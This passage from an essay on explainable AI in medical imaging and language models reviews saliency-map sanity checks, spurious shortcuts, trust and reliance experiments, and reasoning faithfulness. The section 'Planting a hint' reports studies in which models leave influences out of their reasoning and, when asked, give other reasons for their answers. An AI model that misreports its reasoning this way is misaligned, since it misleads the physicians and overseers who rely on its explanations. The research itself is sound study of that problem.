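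The bird was still visible in maps from integrated gradients, another popular method, after several layers had been randomised. But the method also marks whether each pixel counts for or against the answer, and these signs no longer matched those in the original map. A person glancing at the two maps could easily have missed the difference.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the test's result depends on the images and the task, so failing it is weaker evidence against a method than it seems. The paper used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the right answer. On these, Guided Backpropagation's maps highlighted the relevant object and differed from its maps for a random network, so the method passed.

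A map that passes that test depends on what the network learned, but it could still highlight the wrong regions. A more direct check is to cover the highlighted regions and see whether the prediction changes more than when other regions are covered. However, covering part of an X-ray with a grey square makes it unlike anything in the training data, which may change the prediction for that reason alone. Some researchers therefore fill the gap with more natural-looking content. Others retrain the network on images without the highlighted regions. Using retraining, Sara Hooker and colleagues found that several methods did little better than a random ranking of the pixels.

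*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tests medical heatmaps in three ways. It compares them with regions that experts marked, checks that they overlap those regions more than boxes placed elsewhere, and covers 256 patches of each image in turn. Networks trained specifically to classify chest X-rays passed all three tests, but every vision-language model, which handles both images and text, failed at least one. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a method that works for one type of model will work for another.

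### A good map beside a wrong answer

A heatmap can pass the randomisation test and still be no help in finding errors. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them there, at another American hospital and at two in Vietnam. Between 47% and 66% of the abnormalities the networks reported were false alarms, depending on the network and the site. The Grad-CAM maps of both networks changed completely when the weights were randomised, as they should.

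Chapagai and colleagues measured how much each heatmap concentrated on the chest and tested whether this measure separated correct findings from false alarms. At the training hospital, the area under the curve was 0.48 for one network and 0.52 for the other, which is about as good as guessing. The networks' confidence did better, at 0.65 and 0.66. Adding the heatmap measure to an error detector based on confidence did not improve it by more than 0.011 at any site.

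In Vietnam, it made the detector for one network worse. The detector had learned from the training hospital's data that findings with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong, after accounting for confidence, but in Vietnam they were more likely to be right.

| Findings kept, in Vietnam, for one network | Share that were false alarms |
|---|---|
| All | 56.6% |
| The half with the highest confidence | 42.1% |
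| The half with maps most concentrated on the chest | 50.3% |

A network reports a false finding because something in the chest resembles a disease, so a faithful map highlights the chest. For one of the networks, the map's values add up to the network's score for the finding, apart from a constant. The map shows where the evidence for the finding lies, but that evidence can be misleading.

This limits the check used by Ferrario and Loi's dermatologist, who rejected a prediction because the heatmap highlighted pixels far from the lesion. In the same chest-imaging network, fewer than 3% of the reported findings had heatmaps that concentrated on the chest less than an evenly coloured map would. A radiologist who relied on such an obvious warning would miss nearly all of the false alarms.

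However, Chapagai and colleagues did not test how radiologists use the maps. A radiologist might notice that a map highlights the wrong part of the lung, which the study's measure does not capture, and object to the network's finding. This would happen often. On findings that radiologists had located, the same network's map peaked inside the marked area 57.5% of the time, while other radiologists pointed to the right place 88.8% of the time. Many of the objections would be mistaken, because the abnormality was there.

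### Shortcuts nobody suspects

The pneumonia researchers feared errors they had not thought of. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations of neural networks reveal such errors. They planted shortcuts in the training data. In one case, they added a hospital's tag to the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty, and trained a network to estimate bone age. They counted a network as relying on a shortcut if adding the shortcut to other images changed more than 85% of the predictions to the class it had been paired with in training.

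Heatmaps of the network highlighted the tag when an image contained it, so an engineer who already suspected that the network relied on the tag could confirm the suspicion. An engineer who had no such suspicion might look only at images without the tag, and the heatmaps for those images gave no clear sign of a problem. Heatmaps also tended to highlight the tag when the network did not use it, which could lead an engineer to reject a sound model. When the shortcut was a blurred background, heatmaps did not reliably reveal it, even in images that contained it.

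Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, how likely they were to recommend a network that recognised dog breeds, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For networks that relied on a shortcut, the median score was 4 without explanations. Among people who did not know about possible shortcuts, it was 3 with any of three kinds of explanation, so they became less enthusiastic but did not reject the networks.

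Among people the researchers had warned, only one method brought the median down to 2. It measures how much a concept the user chooses, such as stripes, affects the output, and it worked when people already knew what to ask about. However, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, also published in 2022, uses a different measure and argues that some explanations may detect unsuspected shortcuts.

Some of the best-known successes are also open to doubt. In 2019 Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues reported that heatmaps had exposed a network that recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, point out that nobody had checked whether the maps would have highlighted the watermark even if the network had not relied on it. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first, 80% of the dogs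 and 20% of the cats had a watermark. In the second, half of each had one, so the watermark did not help to tell them apart. The third had no watermarks.

Only the first group of networks learned the shortcut, and their area under the curve fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being a clue. Yet the heatmaps of all three groups gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that importance, depending on the method, while whether the network had learned to use it as a clue explained at most 3% when the first two groups were compared.

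Some of these maps may still have been faithful. Watermarks can disturb a network trained without them, and the third group did become slightly less accurate on watermarked images. But an engineer can't tell from a highlighted watermark whether the network has learned a shortcut, which is what she wants to know. Clark and colleagues found that the maps mostly followed conspicuous features such as brightness. With several methods, watermarks even lost importance when the researchers reversed how the files encoded light and dark, which left the pictures unchanged.

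The side markers on X-rays are conspicuous too, so DeGrave and colleagues' heatmaps would have been weak evidence without the swaps. A hospital can do a similar experiment by replacing the side markers in 300 randomly chosen scans with those of another hospital. If no prediction changes, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the share of such scans in which the swap would change the prediction. The hospital then has grounds not to recheck the system when it orders new markers. It would need a separate experiment to test the effect of the patients' position.

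Such experiments also answer part of Durán and Pozzi's regress argument that every program that explains a system needs another program to check it. Swapping the markers can be done with only the original system and some altered images, without a third program.

### Planting a hint

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to offer a much fuller explanation than a heatmap. Researchers test whether this reasoning is faithful by planting a known influence. They might ask a model a multiple-choice question twice, adding a note the second time that an expert favours option C. If the model chooses C only when the note is there, the note affected its answer, and a faithful account would mention it.

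Miles Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models often gave biased answers with explanations that omitted the source of the bias. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues reported that newer models trained to reason at length could also leave important influences out of their written reasoning, and Iván Arcuschin and colleagues reported that models corrected their own mistakes without showing the correction.

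Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, which almost always included Albert Einstein. Then they inserted a sentence at the start of the model's reasoning, as if the model had written it. In an extreme version, the reason for rejecting Einstein was hatred for humans, and in a plausible version it was that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. Afterwards they asked the model why it had left him out.

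| Model | Still listed the item: extreme reason | Still listed the item: plausible reason | Admitted the extreme reason | Admitted the plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Without the planted sentence, all three models listed the expected item more than 99% of the time, so the sentence changed their answers. When asked, they mostly gave other reasons, such as wanting a range of scientific fields. The admission rates appear to include lists that still contained the item, where there was nothing to admit. This could make DeepSeek-R1 look less open than it is, but it matters little for Qwen3-8B, which usually dropped the item and almost never gave the extreme reason.

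The experiment shows that reasoning written before an answer can influence the answer, and that an explanation written afterwards may not mention that influence. A physician who asks a language model why it suggested pneumonia gets an explanation written after the answer. She would do better to read the reasoning that came before it, though the earlier studies show that this reasoning can also leave things out.

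If a model's explanations mention every planted hint, that is evidence that they will mention other hints of that kind, but they may still omit different kinds. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-235B was four times as likely to mention the plausible reason as the extreme one, so a test with only plausible reasons would have made its explanations look far more complete.

### Correct answers, valid arguments and faithful reports

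Written reasoning can go wrong in ways that a heatmap cannot because it is also an argument, which is valid if its conclusion follows from its assumptions. A model's answer can be correct even when its argument is invalid, and a valid argument may not faithfully report how the model reached the answer. The following imaginary cases show how correctness, validity and faithfulness can occur without one another when a model reads an X-ray and the patient's laboratory results.

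| What happened | Correct answer | Valid argument | Faithful report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model recognised a side marker but argued from a shadow on the lung that really was there | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model used the wrong laboratory result, which happened to have the same value as the right one, and wrote that it had used it | Yes | No | Yes |
| The model misread a laboratory result, reasoned well from it and wrote that down | No | Yes | Yes |

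Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, compared the first two properties in small language models they trained on artificial arithmetic problems. Each problem comes with an exact record of the quantities each step needs, so a program can check every line of a written solution. In one problem, the number of manatees in a marsh and the number of salivary glands in a manatee are both 21. A solution that used the first number in place of the second would reach the right answer, but the program would reject it.

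A model was trained on valid solutions to problems with up to 15 steps. When it answered 15-step problems correctly, only 0.5% of its solutions were invalid. On 23-step problems, this rose to 31.6%. Just over half of these invalid solutions were well formed and contained no arithmetic errors, so a reader would have had to compare them with the problem to notice what was wrong.

The researchers then trained another model on problems paired with solutions to different problems. It still answered 82% of familiar problems correctly, although it never wrote a valid solution. Most of the problems it got right were short. A model trained to give only the answer did better, with 87.6%, so the swapped solutions were evidently not what made the other model's answers right.

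Invalid reasoning can still help a model find the answer, though. A third model learned from solutions in which the words and numbers in the first 30% of sentences were jumbled. It solved 75% of the 15-step problems, compared with 25% for the model that wrote no solutions, even though nobody could follow its text as an argument.

Puduppully and colleagues do not measure faithfulness, which is whether a model's written solution reflects how it reached its answer. A model may compute the answer properly in its hidden layers but write an invalid solution, or write a valid solution without using it. They also warn against extending their figures to the much larger models that people use. But their models had clean training data and no incentive to hide anything, so deception and bad examples cannot explain why validity declined on harder problems. A hospital that finds a model's written reasoning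 sound on routine cases should test it again on difficult ones.

Which property matters depends on what the user wants to do. A user can accept a single answer if the argument for it is valid and its assumptions are true, however the model arrived at it. Mathematicians can accept a proof that a computer has checked without knowing how an AI system found it, and a physician can look for the shadow on the lung herself. But checking one answer gives her no reason to skip the next check, as with the employer who checked a job applicant's experience. For the next patient, a model that relies on side markers could write an equally convincing argument about a shadow that isn't there.

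## Telling warranted trust from felt trust in experiments

A physician who finds an explanation convincing may trust a system more, whether or not the explanation is true. To learn whether her trust is warranted, meaning that the system's trustworthiness causes it, researchers have to change the system and see whether her trust changes too. Jacovi and colleagues propose a test with three steps:

1. Measure how much people trust the system.
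2. Make the system better or worse at its task.
3. Measure their trust again.

To test whether users' trust in a system is warranted, researchers can make the system worse by handicapping it, or better by replacing it with an oracle, a stand-in that always gives the right answer. The more users' trust changes in response, the more warranted it was. The screen, wording and brand name should stay the same, or users may react to those instead. The layout of the explanations should also stay the same, but the altered system has to generate new ones, because explanations from the old version would no longer be faithful.

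The direction of a change in trust matters as well as its size. If people trust a system more after it gets worse, their trust does not follow its quality.

The test also needs a comparison group whose system stays the same, because trust can change without any change in the system. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) told people, halfway through a task, how often they and a model had been right. In all ten groups, people agreed with the model more in the second half, although it had not improved. They had probably learned that it was better at the task than they were.

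Researchers can also run the reverse test, changing the system's appearance but not its quality. If trust changes, at least part of it depends on something other than quality. Many of the best-known experiments on explanations use this design.

### Why a questionnaire is not enough

A questionnaire measures felt trust at one moment. Ferrario and Loi describe a trained physician who knows an AI system's patterns of error and an enthusiastic one who likes its interface. Both might rate their trust at six out of seven, so the rating wouldn't show whose trust is warranted. Asking for their reasons would help, but people don't always know what has influenced them.

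Giving the questionnaire before and after a change in the system would show whether its quality affects felt trust. But patients are safer only if the physician's behaviour also changes, which does not always happen. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, showed 1,224 people a model's predictions, each with a confidence score. In one comparison, people who saw high scores thought the same predictions were about seven percentage points more likely to be correct, but they did not reliably follow them more often.

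Measuring felt trust may also require more than one scale. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, argue that trust and distrust may be separate dimensions, so someone could expect a lot from a system and still be wary of it. On a single scale from distrust to trust, that person might choose the midpoint, and so might someone with no opinion. Visser and colleagues acknowledge that there is still little evidence for two dimensions.

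### Something to lose

According to Jacovi and colleagues, trust requires risk. When people in an experiment label sentences they can easily understand, they do not depend on the machine and lose nothing when it is wrong. Asking them whether they trust it then measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. Jacovi and colleagues examined seven datasets that researchers commonly use to test explanations of language models, and judged that only two or three involved both enough effort and enough potential harm. In one of these, the task is to decide whether an article about a clinical trial reports that a treatment had an effect.

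Risk matters just as much if trust means reliance with little monitoring. A person with nothing to lose has no reason to check the system, so not checking it does not show that they trust it.

Online experiments usually create risk by paying people for correct answers. Yin and colleagues gave half of their participants ten cents for each correct prediction, on top of a flat $1.50. The bonus had no significant effect on how often people followed the model or how much they said they trusted it. Stakes may matter less than theorists think, or ten cents may be too little to make anyone feel vulnerable. Yin and colleagues caution that doctors making life-or-death decisions may behave differently.

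### What raises felt trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust. This means explainability accounts for about 4% (0.2 squared) of the variation in trust. They call the correlation "moderate" in their abstract, but it is weak on the scale they use, where moderate correlations start at 0.3.

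The true correlation also varies around this average, and is estimated to range from roughly 0 to 0.4 depending on the study. About 78% of the variation between the studies' results reflected real differences instead of chance.

Sixty of the 90 studies measured trust with surveys and questionnaires, so the average mostly describes felt trust. If the same people rated both how explainable and how trustworthy a system seemed, a good general impression of it could have raised both ratings.

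A more basic problem is that the correlation doesn't reflect whether the systems were any good. For example, people in an experiment might rate their trust in a good system and a bad one from 1 to 7.

| Explanation | Trust in the good system | Trust in the bad system | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Reassuring | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Informative | 7 | 3 | 5 |

The reassuring explanation raises average trust, so it would contribute a positive correlation to a meta-analysis. The informative explanation would contribute a correlation of zero, although it is the only one that makes trust depend on quality. The correlation is therefore not evidence for or against trust being warranted.

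An explanation can raise felt trust without containing any information. The psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues sent a researcher to ask people at a library photocopier whether she could go first. When she wanted to copy only five pages, 60% of people agreed if she gave no reason, 94% if she said she was in a rush, and 93% if she said she had to make copies.

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) looked for the same effect in a nutrition app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations, and ten saw empty ones, for example that the app needed her details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten saw fuller explanations, which mentioned calories and nutritional values and stated how certain the system was.

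| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Fuller explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" (median, 1 to 5) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Chose the recommended salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Eight of the ten people with empty explanations agreed that they had understood how the app processed the data. But the researchers had fixed the recommendations in advance, without an algorithm, so even the fuller explanations described a calculation that never took place. None of the trust in the app can have been warranted, because the app had no ability to base it on. With only ten people in each group, the study cannot show how large the effect is.

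Bad explanations do not always persuade people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to guess whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Those who received plausible but unfaithful explanations were less likely to follow the AI. Participants tended to go with their own intuitions about the songs. Eiband and colleagues, by contrast, had people choose meals for someone else to keep their own tastes from affecting the result.

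Explanations can also make people trust a system too little. In an image-classification experiment, participants significantly underestimated the system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019, *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*). They had seen the system's results, but judged it partly by whether it seemed to reason as they would. A hospital could stop using a good system for the same reason, if the system relies on real signs of disease that its doctors do not recognise.

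Expertise gives only limited protection against unwarranted trust. Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues studied data scientists using popular interpretability tools. Few could correctly describe what the tools' charts showed, and the participants tended to trust the tools too much. Jacovi and colleagues note that these data scientists developed unwarranted trust despite having some mathematical understanding of the models.

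Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani showed that misleading explanations can lead people to trust a biased model. Their model used race and gender to decide who should get bail. Some of the explanations they produced left out both and named more acceptable features correlated with them. Participants who knew the field were much more willing to trust the model with these explanations than with ones that mentioned race and gender. The model was the same in both cases, so only the explanations could account for the difference in trust. The misleading explanations also predicted the model's outputs well, so a user could not have exposed them just by comparing them with the model's decisions.

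### How weakly reliance follows quality

In their main experiment, Yin and colleagues tested whether people rely more on a model when they are told it is more accurate. The 1,994 participants predicted whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. For each of 40 couples, they made a prediction, saw the model's and could then change their own. Some had read that the model was right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data, and others had read nothing about its accuracy. All participants saw the same model predictions.

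The agreement rates for the first half (81% among people who had read "95%" and 75% among people who had read "60%") come from Buijsman. They are approximate because Yin and colleagues show them only in a bar chart. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) puts them at about 80% and 75%.

The six-point gap understates the effect, because people often agreed with the model before they saw its prediction. If someone's first guess matches the model's in 65 cases out of 100, she has to switch in 10 of the other 35 to reach 75% agreement and in 16 to reach 81%, so her rate of switching would rise from 29% to 46%. Stated accuracy still explained only about 6% of the variation in switching between Yin and colleagues' participants.

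Observed accuracy mattered more than stated accuracy. Halfway through the experiment, participants learned that the model had been right in 80% of the cases so far. After that, stated accuracy explained only about 1% of the variation in switching.

In a further experiment with 1,042 people, the model got 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 cases right, and everyone then saw the same predictions for the next 20. According to Buijsman, people agreed with the model about 75% of the time if they had seen it get 55% right, 80% to 85% of the time if they had seen it get 80% right, and 85% to 90% of the time if they had seen a perfect record. Agreement rose by only 10 to 15 points when observed accuracy rose by 45.

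Rechkemmer and Yin found a similar pattern with the same task. Before any feedback, people in one set of groups who read that the model was 90% accurate agreed with it only 2.9 points more often than those who read that it was 60% accurate. After feedback, people who had seen the model get 95% of cases right switched to its answer 0.75 standard deviations more often than those who had seen it get 55% right, while the corresponding effect of stated accuracy was 0.19 standard deviations.

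Stated accuracy has a weak effect, possibly because people do not grasp what a percentage means in practice. He and colleagues tested this with 281 people deciding on loan applications. Some read that the system was 75% accurate, and others also read a comparison, for example that this was about as accurate as a five-day weather forecast. The comparisons slightly raised felt trust in some cases but had no significant effect on reliance. He and colleagues suspect that people overestimated their own skill. In a pilot study, people working without the system got only 43% of the loan decisions right.

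Other information about a model also has inconsistent effects. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018) found that people could predict the outputs of a simple, transparent model better than those of a hidden one, but did not follow the transparent model more closely. In *Misplaced Trust* (2020), information about a model made people follow both its right and its wrong advice more often.

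These experiments show that reliance responds to a system's quality, but the participants had an easier task than physicians usually do. Yin and colleagues told people the model's score, whereas a physician usually has to notice for herself that a system has got worse, which is hard from a few dozen cases.

The usual procedure also limits what experiments can show about monitoring, because participants who make their own prediction before they see the model's have already done the whole task. The experiment can show whether they defer to the model but not whether they would have skipped the work. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), 20 used a multi-step procedure.

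### A sample experiment

Researchers could test whether explanations produce warranted trust in a system that checks chest X-rays for pneumonia. Participants, who might be medical students, see 120 scans in two halves of 60. Each scan appears with the system's answer, and participants don't have to give their own answer first. They can submit an answer straight away or pay 20 cents for an expert reading that settles the case. Each wrong answer they submit costs them a dollar.

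In the first half, the system is right 90% of the time, so accepting an answer unchecked costs 10 cents on average, less than the price of a check. In the second half, its accuracy stays at 90% for some participants and falls to 70% for others, while the screen looks the same. At 70%, an unchecked answer costs 30 cents on average, more than the price of a check. A participant who knew the system's accuracy but could not tell its right answers from its wrong ones should check every answer at 70% and none at 90%.

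Within each of these two conditions, one group gets no explanations, one gets empty ones ("the system has analysed the image and found signs of pneumonia") and one gets real ones. All six groups learn the true diagnosis for every third scan after a short delay, just as physicians eventually find out what happened to some of their patients.

The researchers measure monitoring by how often participants pay for a check and how long they spend on each scan, and reliance by how often they submit the system's answer without a check. After each half, participants fill in a questionnaire with separate questions about trust and distrust. Participants also estimate the system's accuracy and give their reasons, which helps to show whether their trust is calibrated and justified.

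The following invented results for the second half would count as evidence of warranted trust.

| Explanation | Outputs checked, system still at 90% | Outputs checked, system down to 70% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 45% | 15 points |
| Empty | 15% | 25% | 10 points |
| Real | 15% | 70% | 55 points |

Without explanations, participants notice some of the system's decline from the diagnoses they learn later. With empty explanations, they check less both when the system is good and when it is bad, so the extra trust is unwarranted. With real explanations, they check just as little while the system is good, but far more once it gets worse. If real explanations had led to the same amount of checking as empty ones, the researchers would have to conclude that they only reassured people, however high the questionnaire scores were.

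An effect that large would be easy to detect, but the effects in published experiments are much smaller. Suppose the share of outputs that people check has a standard deviation of 25 points within each group, and the decline raises that share by 10 points more with real explanations than with empty ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the researchers would need about 200 people in each group, or 1,200 in all. Few hospitals could recruit that many physicians, which helps explain why most such experiments use laypeople online.

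The results would also apply only to the kind of fault the researchers introduced. If the system got worse because it started relying on markers at the edge of the image, a heatmap might reveal this. But if it began to mistake harmless shadows in the lung for pneumonia, the heatmaps would still highlight the chest, and the real explanations might work no better than the empty ones. The researchers should therefore repeat the second half with the faults hospitals are most likely to meet, such as a drop in accuracy after buying a new scanner.

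## Testing whether explanations help people reject wrong answers

A physician can trust a good system more than a bad one and still be unable to tell which of its answers are wrong. If explanations help her judge individual answers, she should follow more of the right ones without following more of the wrong ones. Counting how often she agrees with the system can't show this, because accepting more wrong answers also raises agreement.

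### Two measures of appropriate reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures of reliance, one for correct advice and one for wrong advice. Each participant answers a question alone, sees the system's advice and then answers again. The measures leave out cases where the advice matches the first answer, because it is then impossible to know whether the person relied on the system or on themselves.

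relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice / cases where the person started wrong and the advice was right

relative self-reliance = refusals of wrong advice / cases where the person started right and the advice was wrong

Suppose a physician reads 100 scans for pneumonia before seeing an AI system's answers. She and the system agree on 60 scans, and 50 of those answers are right. On the other 40, the system is right 25 times and she is right 15 times. Alone, she would get 65 scans right and the system would get 75. The table compares what might happen with no explanations, with explanations that only persuade her, and with explanations that help her judge the answers.

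| | No explanation | Persuasive | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches to correct advice, out of 25 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Refuses wrong advice, out of 15 | 12 | 9 | 12 |
| Relative AI reliance | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Relative self-reliance | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| Final answers that match the system's | 73% | 81% | 78% |
| Final answers that are right | 72% | 74% | 77% |

The persuasive explanations make her 20 percentage points more likely to switch, whether the advice is right or wrong. She is no better at telling right advice from wrong, but she gets two more scans right because the system is right in most of their disagreements. With the informative explanations, she agrees with the system less often than with the persuasive ones, and does better than either she or the system would alone. Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only if the person and the system do better together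 than either would alone, which is a strict standard when the system is already very accurate.

Choosing between explanations using simpler measures would lead to the wrong choice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also uses the agreement fraction, which is the share of final answers that match the system's, and the switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the system's answer. In the example, the switch fraction is higher with persuasive explanations (53%) than with informative ones (45%).

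### Highlighted words

Schemmer and colleagues applied their measures in the study of deceptive hotel reviews that Buijsman cites. They analysed the answers of 199 people, who each judged 16 reviews and earned 12 cents for every correct decision. They chose the reviews so that half of the system's advice was wrong, far more than usual. About half of the participants also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the advice.

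Highlights raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Relative self-reliance went from 71.9% to 69.5%, a change that could easily be due to chance. (Buijsman's 72% figure for how often people kept their own answer is the rate when the advice was wrong and there were no highlights.) Trust ratings were nearly the same in the two groups, at 4.45 and 4.40 out of 7.

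Schemmer and colleagues infer that the highlights did more than make people readier to agree with advice, since that would also have significantly reduced self-reliance. But with about 100 people in each group, the results are also compatible with self-reliance falling by about ten percentage points. Schemmer and colleagues also infer from the high rate of self-reliance that people could recognise wrong advice. Without highlights, though, people switched to correct advice 29.6% of the time and to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, so they seem mostly to have stuck with their first answer. With highlights, the gap between these rates grew from 1.5 to 8.4 percentage points, which is encouraging, but the study was too small to rule out chance.

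Other explanations have produced the trade-off shown in the invented table. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples switched to correct advice more often than people who saw only which features mattered. But they rejected wrong advice somewhere between 1 and 25 points less often than people who saw no explanation.

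*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyses Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment to see whether people accepted the AI's advice in the right cases. Telling people the system's accuracy helped them do so more than showing them heatmaps did, presumably because only the accuracy figure indicates how often the advice is correct.

### When the system is no better than the user

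Early studies often reported that explanations improved decisions, but *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the systems in these studies were usually far more accurate than the people. Anything that made people agree with the system more often would therefore have looked helpful. In one study, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the system alone 87.0% and the two together 74.6%, so people would have done better by accepting every answer.

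Bansal and colleagues ran experiments with 1,626 people and AI systems about as accurate as the participants. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. The systems were correct on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the test questions. Some participants saw the system's advice with a confidence score, and others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for reviews and a short written argument for test questions. Participants who judged reviews earned a bonus for getting more than 90% right, which they could not do by copying the system.

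With confidence scores alone, people got 89% of the beer reviews right, compared with 82% for people without help and 84% for the system. People who also saw an explanation of the system's answer got 88%. No explanation, even one written by experts, did significantly better than confidence scores alone in any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and test questions, explaining the system's answer made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

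The exception was book reviews, where explaining the system's wrong answers improved accuracy by 5%. Most people could see these mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that this made them wary of the system.

Researchers also tried showing people an argument for the alternative answer whenever the system's confidence was low. People then agreed less with doubtful advice, but their final accuracy did not significantly improve. One possible reason is that people who suspect an answer is wrong may still not know the right one.

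### Clinicians and a biased model

These participants were mostly online workers, who might miss errors that a professional would catch. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

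Two of the cases came without AI predictions, to measure the clinicians' unaided accuracy. Six came with a model's predictions, and the researchers had made some of the models systematically biased. Of the clinicians, 226 also saw image-based explanations of the predictions and 231 did not.

Clinicians were 4.4 points more accurate with a standard model and explanations than without AI. This gain includes the effect of the predictions themselves, so it does not show that the explanations helped. Biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Adding explanations recovered only 2.3 of these points, which was not statistically significant. Accuracy was still about nine points lower than without AI.

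In Ferrario and Loi's example, a dermatologist rejects a bad prediction because its heatmap looks wrong. The clinicians in this experiment also saw explanations for bad predictions, but these mostly did not help them reject the predictions. However, each clinician saw only a few predictions, so they had little chance to learn what a biased model's explanations look like.

### Reasoning traces and arguments for and against

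Someone reading a heatmap has to work out why a region matters. A language model can write out an argument instead, which is easier to follow but may also persuade people of a wrong answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this by having high school graduates judge a model's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants mostly could not check the answers themselves.

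Each person saw eight problems, four with right answers and four with wrong ones, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answers. Another also saw the reasoning trace, the text that the model, DeepSeek R1, generated before answering. A third saw a summary of the trace, which is closer to what many commercial products display. The fourth saw an argument for the answer, and the fifth saw arguments for and against it, all written by a different model after the answer was generated.

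| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap | Accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 40.9% |

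Palod and colleagues call the last column false trust. They conclude that traces and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are right, and that only arguments for and against really help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures are more favorable to the other explanations than this conclusion suggests. People with traces accepted many more right answers than people with no explanation, and about the same share of wrong ones. False trust was lower with every kind of explanation than with none. Only the one-sided argument led people to accept more wrong answers than they did with no explanation, by about four points.

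The differences are also uncertain. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a difference between two groups of less than about 14 points could plausibly be due to chance. Arguments for and against reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by only about 7 points. Traces and one-sided arguments increased the acceptance of right answers by about 14 points, which is just large enough to make chance unlikely, but only if one ignores that each person made several judgements.

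People's ratings of the explanations are more worrying. After each problem, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments, although the model that wrote these had not produced the answer. They said yes for 56.5% of the traces, the only text the AI produced while working out its answer.

People also relied far too much on whether a trace seemed helpful. They accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they did not. The published rates imply that about 55% and 44% of those answers were right, so acceptance differed by 51 points when accuracy differed by only 11. People who saw arguments for and against accepted 59.7% of answers when they found the explanation helpful and 50.9% when they did not, and about 53% and 43% of those answers were right. Their acceptance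 therefore changed by roughly the right amount. This is better evidence for two-sided explanations than the overall rates are, though it too rests on only 25 people.

The most helpful explanation also depended on what people knew. Those who thought they might solve a problem with more time judged 64.0% of answers correctly when they saw arguments for and against, compared with 51.8% when they saw summaries and 47.4% when they saw no explanation. Those who could not solve it did best with traces, judging 58.9% correctly.

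### Flaws that readers miss

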